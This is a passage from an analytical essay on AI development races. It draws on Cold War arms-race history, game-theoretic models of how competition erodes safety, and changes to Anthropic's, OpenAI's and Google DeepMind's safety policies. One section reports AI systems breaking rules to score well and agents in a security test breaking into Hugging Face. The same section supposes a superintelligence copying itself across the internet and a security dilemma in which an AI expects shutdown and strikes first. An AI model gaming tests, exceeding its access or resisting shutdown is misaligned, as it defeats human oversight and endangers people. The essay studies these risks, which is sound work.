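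Earlier estimates had rested partly on what Soviet factories could produce if they tried, and the Soviet government had encouraged the overestimate. The correction came too late to prevent a build-up. The United States had deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Khrushchev's bluff had helped to create the American lead he feared, though the US armed services and their suppliers wanted the missiles anyway. Rivals in AI have similar reasons to exaggerate, because a company that claims to be close to AGI attracts money and staff.

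### Deadlines and accidents

People who worry about an AI race often say that rushing causes accidents. Two Cold War cases support this claim, one more strongly than the other.

On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, a nuclear site in north-west England, discovered that one of its two reactors was on fire. The reactors made plutonium for Britain's bombs. The government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it, and hoped a successful test would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. To raise output for the weapons programme, engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges. They had also added cartridges of lithium and magnesium to make tritium for the weapons. The fire burned for about two days, and the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later estimates suggest that the radiation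 may have caused about 240 cancers.

The pressure to produce is well documented, but its connection to the fire is uncertain. The fire began while operators were heating the reactor to release energy stored in its graphite. An official inquiry found that they had heated it a second time too soon and too fast, partly because the instruments did not measure the hottest places. This design fault would have misled operators on any timetable. Experts still disagree about whether the fire started in a uranium cartridge or in one containing lithium and magnesium. If it started in a lithium and magnesium cartridge, the hurry to build a hydrogen bomb was close to being the direct cause. Rivalry clearly shaped the response to the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the inquiry's full report because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States.

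The evidence that the Soviet Union took an avoidable risk is stronger for Soyuz 1. By April 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. The Soviet Union had attempted three uncrewed launches of its new Soyuz spacecraft. One craft destroyed itself on the way down, one rocket caught fire on the launch pad, and the last craft landed with a hole burned in its heat shield. Officials still put a cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, on the next one. He died on April 24 when the main parachute failed to open and the reserve parachute tangled.

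It is less clear who insisted on the launch. The famous story that Soviet leaders ignored a list of 203 faults from engineers comes largely from a former KGB officer speaking many years later, and historians have doubts about it. One more test might not have saved Komarov, since the parachute had worked on the previous flight. Still, if the programme had waited for a clean test flight, it would not have launched him that April.

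We can't tell from either case how much a deadline raises the risk of an accident, because people remember the deadlines that ended in disaster and forget many that did not. The Apollo programme, for example, lost three astronauts in a fire during a ground test in January 1967 and still met its deadline to land on the Moon by the end of the decade. After the fire, NASA stopped crewed flights for about 20 months and redesigned the capsule. Programmes under pressure can slow down after an accident if it is small enough to recover from.

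### Which limits held?

Rivals have often agreed to limit weapons, and these agreements worked best for things that each side could count.

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new battleships for years. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. All five governments also wanted to save money after the war. American codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegation, so the American negotiators knew how small a share Japan would accept.

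The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a race to build battleships but encouraged one to build cruisers, because it capped their size but not their number. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Fourteen years is a long time for an arms agreement to last, but the treaty lasted only as long as Japan thought its terms acceptable.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements to limit strategic weapons in May 1972, after the negotiations known as SALT. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and they later cut this to one. The treaty's premise was that one side's defences would push the other to build more missiles to get through them. A second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each country used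 its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Checking compliance with the US-Soviet arms agreements worked fairly well. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. But the agreements limited launchers, which were visible to satellites, and left out the number of warheads on each missile, which was not. Both countries then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads within a decade. The ABM Treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

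Biological weapons were the worst failure. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons completely but had no system of inspection. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons in secret. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

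Those defectors said that many of their colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. An unverified ban can therefore fail even if one side keeps to it, because the other side has no reliable way to know. The ban may even have made cheating more attractive, since a secret programme offered a bigger advantage once the United States had given up its own.

AI development resembles both missile and biological weapons programmes. A large data centre is like a missile silo because it takes a long time to build and satellites can find it. Research on better training methods is more like biological research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and it also has peaceful uses. History suggests that rivals could limit computing power more reliably than research, and that they would then put more effort into research. This is one of the problems facing current talks between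 the United States and China.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ordered the battleships and missiles of earlier races and paid for them with taxes, whereas private companies set the pace in AI. This is a difference of degree, since shipbuilders and arms makers lobbied hard for orders before 1914. But a company can sell its AI model and spend the income on the next one, which was not possible with a battleship. This weakens what Richardson called fatigue, the restraining effect of the cost of arming, because that cost no longer holds back a side that profits from getting ahead.

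An intelligence explosion would change the equations more radically. Richardson assumed that a country's own arms slow its further arming, but here the term −ax would turn positive, and a developer's capabilities would keep growing even if every rival stopped. Smith describes an argument from 1999 that new military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition brings more than the one before, might make Richardson's approach obsolete. Such a race could settle at more than one level of arms, and an agreement might then move both sides from a high level to a low one. But by the same argument, a country that cannot catch up has a reason to look for a different kind of weapon.

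Software is also far easier to steal than a fleet. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. If so, there is less to gain from winning a race. A developer that raced ahead would also be doing much of its rivals' research for them, unless it protected its models far better than governments protected the bomb.

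Satellite photographs resolved the dispute over the missile gap, but they cannot show how capable a rival's AI is. Rendall and colleagues describe tests of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and warn that two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. A country might not even know the state of its own forces if a rival had secretly broken into their computers before the crisis. Richardson could add up arms budgets in pounds, but the size of an AI budget is a poor guide to how much a better training method might be worth.

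The largest difference between past arms races and an AI race is that AI might act on its own. Rendall and colleagues identify two dangers common to both, that a rival will overtake you and that the competition will start a war. An AI race adds the danger that humans will lose control of the technology itself. They point to evidence that current systems already break rules they understand in order to score well, and cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A misaligned superintelligence could do much worse, perhaps by spreading copies of itself across the internet or offering its services to a foreign government with little to lose.

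Past arms races give no guidance on how to deal with an AI system that might act against its own developer. Britain could measure its safety in 1914 by comparing its fleet with Germany's, because its own ships were never going to turn on it. A developer with a long lead in AI could not assume the same of its system. Rendall and colleagues add that people and AI could face a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects people to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

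## Why would close rivals take less care?

Safety work takes time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead. A developer that skips some of it moves faster, but everyone shares the extra danger. The temptation to skip it is usually strongest when rivals are close, because a little speed can then decide who wins. Several economists and political scientists have modeled this problem mathematically. In most of their models, hostile rivals take less care, but the models differ on whether rivals would stop racing if the danger were large enough.

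### How the runner-up limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

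A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but as e rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams, measured on the same scale as safety rather than in months. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can therefore choose a safety level 0.2 higher than the runner-up's and still tie.

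To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up must choose a level just below s − lead. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − lead, so overtaking is worth about that much. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. It has no reason to overtake if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

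The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing first place, so it goes right up to this limit:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up then gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up would overtake, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to it and staying behind only 0.25. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept almost any risk to win.

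In these examples, the leader always wins, and the danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead. A leading developer could therefore cut corners because of a rival that never builds anything dangerous itself.

Two assumptions make this result bleaker: no team can decide against building the AI, and no team thinks a disaster is worse than the success of a rival it hates. Several later models drop one or both of these assumptions.

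### More teams and more information

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners has less effect on who wins.

All n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by the same small amount, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

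s = μ / (en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams grows. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins. With more teams, each one is less likely to win, but it gains just as much from a small cut in safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk both when each team knows only its own capability and when each team knows every team's capability. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

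| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, are careful because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them win. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If every team knows every other team's capability as well, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

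There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and μ is high. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

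It would be easy to conclude that AI developers should keep their progress secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model the highest score always wins. They instead give a team that is ahead by some gap in score a winning probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

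where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity, as before.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams take more care. In one set of examples, with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicly known capabilities are safer than private ones if m, which measures how decisive the race is, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Public knowledge helps in less decisive races because teams that can see they are far behind stop gambling with safety.

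The race to build the atomic bomb arguably became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb would take, and the work became secret and hurried. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so the secrecy and hurry could have come from greater enmity as well as greater certainty.

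Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology extends existing technology. Publishing exact capabilities could be risky if AGI mainly requires more computing power and better versions of current methods, but openness is probably safer if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

In some races, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous overall, because each side's precautions protect it from only part of the danger. AI development may well be like this, since a developer in second place still trains and runs powerful systems.

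A company can know how capable a rival is without having its research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if all companies published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

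### Two states and a shared cost

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two states. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk, and four quantities determine which it chooses.

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, which still brings some benefit from using the other state's AGI.
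- x is the chance that a state at the baseline pace gets there first when the other accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an equal chance.
- c is the expected cost, to each state, of the dangers of acceleration, such as loss of control, misuse or war. Both pay it if either of them accelerates.

If the other state holds back, holding back is worth 0.5A + 0.5B, and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating gains

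(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the other state accelerates, both lose c whatever this one does. Holding back is worth xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Accelerating is therefore better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever coming first is worth more than coming second.

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each state does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, each state prefers to do what the other does, and the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

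If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c = 1, which is below 1.6, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

| c = 1 | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **State 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

With c = 3 they form an assurance game.

| c = 3 | State 2 holds back | State 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
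| **State 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **State 1 accelerates** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

When c = 1, a state that accelerates alone gets 6.6 instead of the 6 it gets if both hold back, so both accelerate and each gets 5. When c = 3, a state that accelerates alone gets only 4.6, so neither wants to accelerate first.

Even then, a state should hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Accelerating improves a state's prospects in the race by 1.6 whatever the other does, but it adds the danger c only if the other would have held back. Holding back is therefore better if c, multiplied by the chance that the other holds back, is more than 1.6. That chance has to be above 53% if c is 3, but only above 10% if c is 16, so even a government that distrusts its rival should hold back if it thinks the danger is great enough.

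The result also depends on how much acceleration changes the odds of winning. If x were 0.45, accelerating would raise a state's expected payoff by only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and even a cost of 1 would produce an assurance game. Close rivals are in more danger because extra speed is more likely to change who wins.

The central argument of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is that if a catastrophe would hit everyone, whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when a developer compares going first with letting a rival go first. A state cannot avoid the harm by holding back, so its best response to a rival's acceleration is to accelerate too, however large the harm (c) is. This differs from the usual case, in which economists expect investors to wait longer when a mistake would be more harmful.

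The expected loss cancels out only if one side's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two states accelerating might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second state to accelerate added more than 1.6 to its own expected loss, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Whether states race regardless of the danger therefore depends partly on how much safer the world would be with one reckless developer instead of two.

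### When the threat of punishment fails

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. Each cooperates as long as the other does, and if one cheats, the other stops cooperating for good. This can work if neither knows which round will be the last and both care enough about the future. If they know the last round in advance, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

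AGI weakens the threat of punishment for cheating, because a state that cheats and gets AGI before its rival can respond never faces the punishment.

In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In a round without AGI, each state earns a return on its AI investment. The return is C if both hold back and D if both accelerate, while a state that accelerates alone earns F. If one state cheats, both accelerate from then on. Rearranging their condition, joint restraint lasts if

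c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is what a cheater loses by giving up the returns from joint restraint until AGI arrives and bearing the cost c when it does. The right side is what the cheater gains, which is a better chance of coming first if AGI arrives before the rival responds, or one round of extra income if it doesn't.

With the earlier numbers and c = 1, ignoring returns before AGI, the condition becomes 1 > 1.6(1 − p), so restraint lasts if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 62.5%. At an 80% chance, a rival that cheats gains 1.28 and loses 1, so restraint fails. The same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma in the one-off game, so repeating the game can sustain restraint while AGI is still far away.

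A round lasts roughly as long as a rival takes to notice the cheating and respond. Its length matters because AGI is more likely to arrive before the rival responds if that takes a year than if it takes a month. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways for states to verify each other's actions.

Ordinary profits can also lead a state to abandon restraint. Suppose the chance of AGI in each round is only 10%, but a cheater earns 1 more for one round than it would if both accelerated. Cheating now gains 0.16 + 0.9 = 1.06 and loses 1, so the state does better by cheating. But if joint restraint earned each state 0.01 more per round than joint acceleration, a cheater would lose another 0.09 over the following rounds, and restraint would hold.

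In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and if the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the companies advance only as fast as safety knowledge does while they are level. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the leader can't expect to keep its lead unchallenged.

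In this model, companies that respond only to their current positions always race if the danger is low enough. At middling danger, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. At high danger, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is. This result is more hopeful than those of the other models because companies that care only about profit could slow down without a law or an agreement.

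Pacing is harder if companies can hide their progress, because a cheater can build a larger lead before rivals see its new capabilities and respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. Those teams use information to judge when cutting corners would benefit them, while rivals who can respond to each other also use it to catch cheating.

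### When safety research makes racers bolder

People who drive safer cars may drive them faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can happen in an AI race too.

Suppose the two states are both holding back, with c = 3, and expect 6 each. Researchers then make accelerated development less dangerous, and c falls to 1. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so both states accelerate and expect only 5 each. Even if c fell to 0.1, they would expect only 5.9 each. The research makes racing much safer but leaves both states worse off, because they were not racing before.

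If the states had already been racing, the same discovery would have raised their expected payoffs from 3 to 5. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which states choose whether to deploy a technology before they learn how to reduce its risks. When rivals are not yet using the riskiest versions of a technology, bolder behaviour can cancel some or all of the benefit of making it safer, and can even increase the total risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model, adds that the effect is probably weaker when companies already perform close to the best they can achieve, because they have less room to become bolder.

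Safety research can still help. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, even though a lower risk of disaster at any given level of capability makes racing more attractive. Faster safety progress lets careful companies advance faster, so they give up less by being careful, whereas a method that makes hasty development less dangerous mainly helps companies that are in a hurry. A single discovery could do both, and it would be hard to tell in advance which effect would be larger.

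*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing one is fairly capable, it may gamble on technology it does not fully understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up.

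In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety when teams know each other's capabilities. Their teams have to choose immediately, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait and learn. American chip controls aim to keep a capable rival behind, but if that rival is desperate enough not to wait, keeping it slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

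### When a state would pause by itself

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a ban on developing superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing to make development as safe as possible. If a state that raced gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of losing control of it, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a disaster to be far worse than a rival's victory.

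Their formulas give exact thresholds. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and luck plays only a small part in who wins. The harm from losing control is then expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, the outcome depends on this harm as follows.

| Cost of losing control | What evenly matched states do |
|---|---|
| **Below about 1.6** | Both race |
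| **About 1.6 to 8.9** | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| **Above about 8.9** | Each pauses even if the other races |

If luck matters twice as much, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to change who wins. The thresholds also depend on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, and so gives a smaller boost in speed, they are about 2.9 and 5.2.

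In another case, one state has a lead of 0.2, luck matters little, and racing carries a 15% risk. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if neither state races, and a 62% chance if it pauses while the other races. When the harm from losing control is set at 2, the leader still prefers to pause, because racing would endanger a victory it will probably get anyway. The state behind prefers to race, and would pause only if the harm were above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Convincing the leading state of the danger is not enough here, because the state behind has less to lose by racing.

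In this model, a state may pause alone because doing so makes its own victory safe. In the RAND model, both states suffer the harm c if either accelerates, so pausing alone achieves nothing. The first assumption is more realistic if only the first superintelligence matters, since a careful winner then removes much of the risk. But if any developer can lose control of a powerful system, including one that comes second, a state that pauses alone is still exposed to the other's mistakes, as the RAND model assumes.

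Roussel and colleagues say the conditions for a ban currently look limited, but think they are improving because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump had cancelled more than a year before their paper appeared. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

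### Putting numbers on the race

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development during the period when AI automates AI research. Companies in the model divide their computing power between improving their systems, making them safer and serving customers. They go too fast because they want to beat their rivals and because each counts only its own share of the harm from a disaster.

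If three companies race, they take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI better than the best human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule binds all three, development takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If they race but each must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance is still about 54%. If only one company slows to the rule's pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than binding all three.

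These figures illustrate how the model works, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the real race is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. Gan then calculated how much arriving earlier must improve a company's odds of winning the prize for the company to choose that speed. The calculation doesn't show that speed affects the real odds that much. The contest for the prize explains about 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but about 44% when that chance is 25%. Each company's neglect of the harm to others explains the rest.

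Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies, provided that the extra ones don't add to the industry's total danger. If every company adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested. This agrees with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results and suggests that mergers or joint projects could reduce the danger, though they would also concentrate power.

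The conclusions of these models depend heavily on how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is, but none of the models can establish either. They also treat each government or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that leaders facing an election may make choices that are bad for their country in the long run. A leader who will be out of office when AGI arrives may care more about being ahead this year than about a danger ten years away.

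Many of the models assume that both sides agree about the danger, but the United States and China may not. In the RAND example, suppose State 1 thinks c is 1 and State 2 thinks it is 3. State 1 accelerates whatever State 2 does. State 2 would hold back if State 1 did, but because State 1 accelerates, State 2 gets 1.4 by holding back and 3 by accelerating, so it accelerates too. One government that doubts the danger is enough to make both race, even if the other understands it.

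## Have AI companies lowered their safety standards because of competition?

At least one company has. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safety fell behind, citing competition as one reason. OpenAI has spent less time testing some of its models, which people involved blamed on competition, although automated tests explain part of the change. But in August and September 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced systems, then shelved a model it had planned to release.

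Pressure from close rivals could lead a company to shorten its tests, move staff and computing power from safety to products, release models early, weaken its promises or share less information. These changes can also happen without competition, because tests get faster, old rules turn out not to work, and managers quarrel. The best evidence that competition was the cause is a statement from someone who took part in the decision. But such a statement may be unreliable, because a company looks better if it blames its rivals than if it admits that it wanted the revenue.

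### Anthropic's promise to pause

Most leading developers have published a policy on the dangerous capabilities their models might gain and the precautions these would require. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In them, developers commonly commit to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the precautions are ready.

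Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted precautions into "AI Safety Levels", and more capable models needed higher levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if precautions fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

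Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on February 24. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is security strong enough to stop most hacking by the most capable state agencies.

Anthropic explains the change in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack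 of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

This is unusually direct evidence of a motive. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of competition it expected, and did not point to any careless rival that had already overtaken it.

Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to competition for rewriting the policy. It had found fixed lists of precautions too rigid, and it considered the science of testing too immature to say in advance exactly which tests would matter. These problems explain why the rules became more flexible, but not why Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do.

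| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **All close competitors can show that they have contained the risk** | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| **A competitor has a much better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

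None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if a close rival is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to do so.

The promises to delay also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improved ninefold in a year, it would have to improve about 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count cases in which AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but the change also means that the promises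 to delay might take effect later.

In February, Anthropic weakened a promise about its future practice, but the research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any precaution it already had. Anthropic also began publishing reports on the overall risk from its models, and it aims to have outside experts review them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still saw a broken commitment. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before having to pause. Rivals now have less reason to believe any similar promise, which makes mutual restraint harder.

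An earlier change did affect current precautions. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its third safety level had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. The timing suggests the approaching launch may have influenced the decision. But launch dates put pressure on companies even without close rivals, so this case is weak evidence that competition was the cause.

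### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document". Under that version, the company would release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower on a four-step scale. It would stop developing a model if the risk remained critical even with safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. It also stopped using the framework to track how persuasive its models are and left that risk to its other rules. Company leaders make the final decision after hearing from an internal safety group.

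The new version added a clause about rivals. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It set four conditions:

- It must confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
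- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause lets the least careful frontier developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 40%. If OpenAI then weakened its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's. The condition on overall risk might forbid such a large cut, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. The duty to announce any adjustment is a better protection, because outsiders would at least know about the change.

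Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It said it might put development on hold in response to a dangerous capability, but did not firmly promise to. In February 2025 it added that it might not follow the framework if other organisations did not adopt similar rules. The argument for this condition was strongest for protecting models from theft, since one company's security does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another.

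Within about a year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition shaped what the companies were willing to promise, but it does not show that any of them has used such a clause to drop a precaution.

Some newer rules are stricter. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, and it also binds rivals in the same market.

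### Less time for testing

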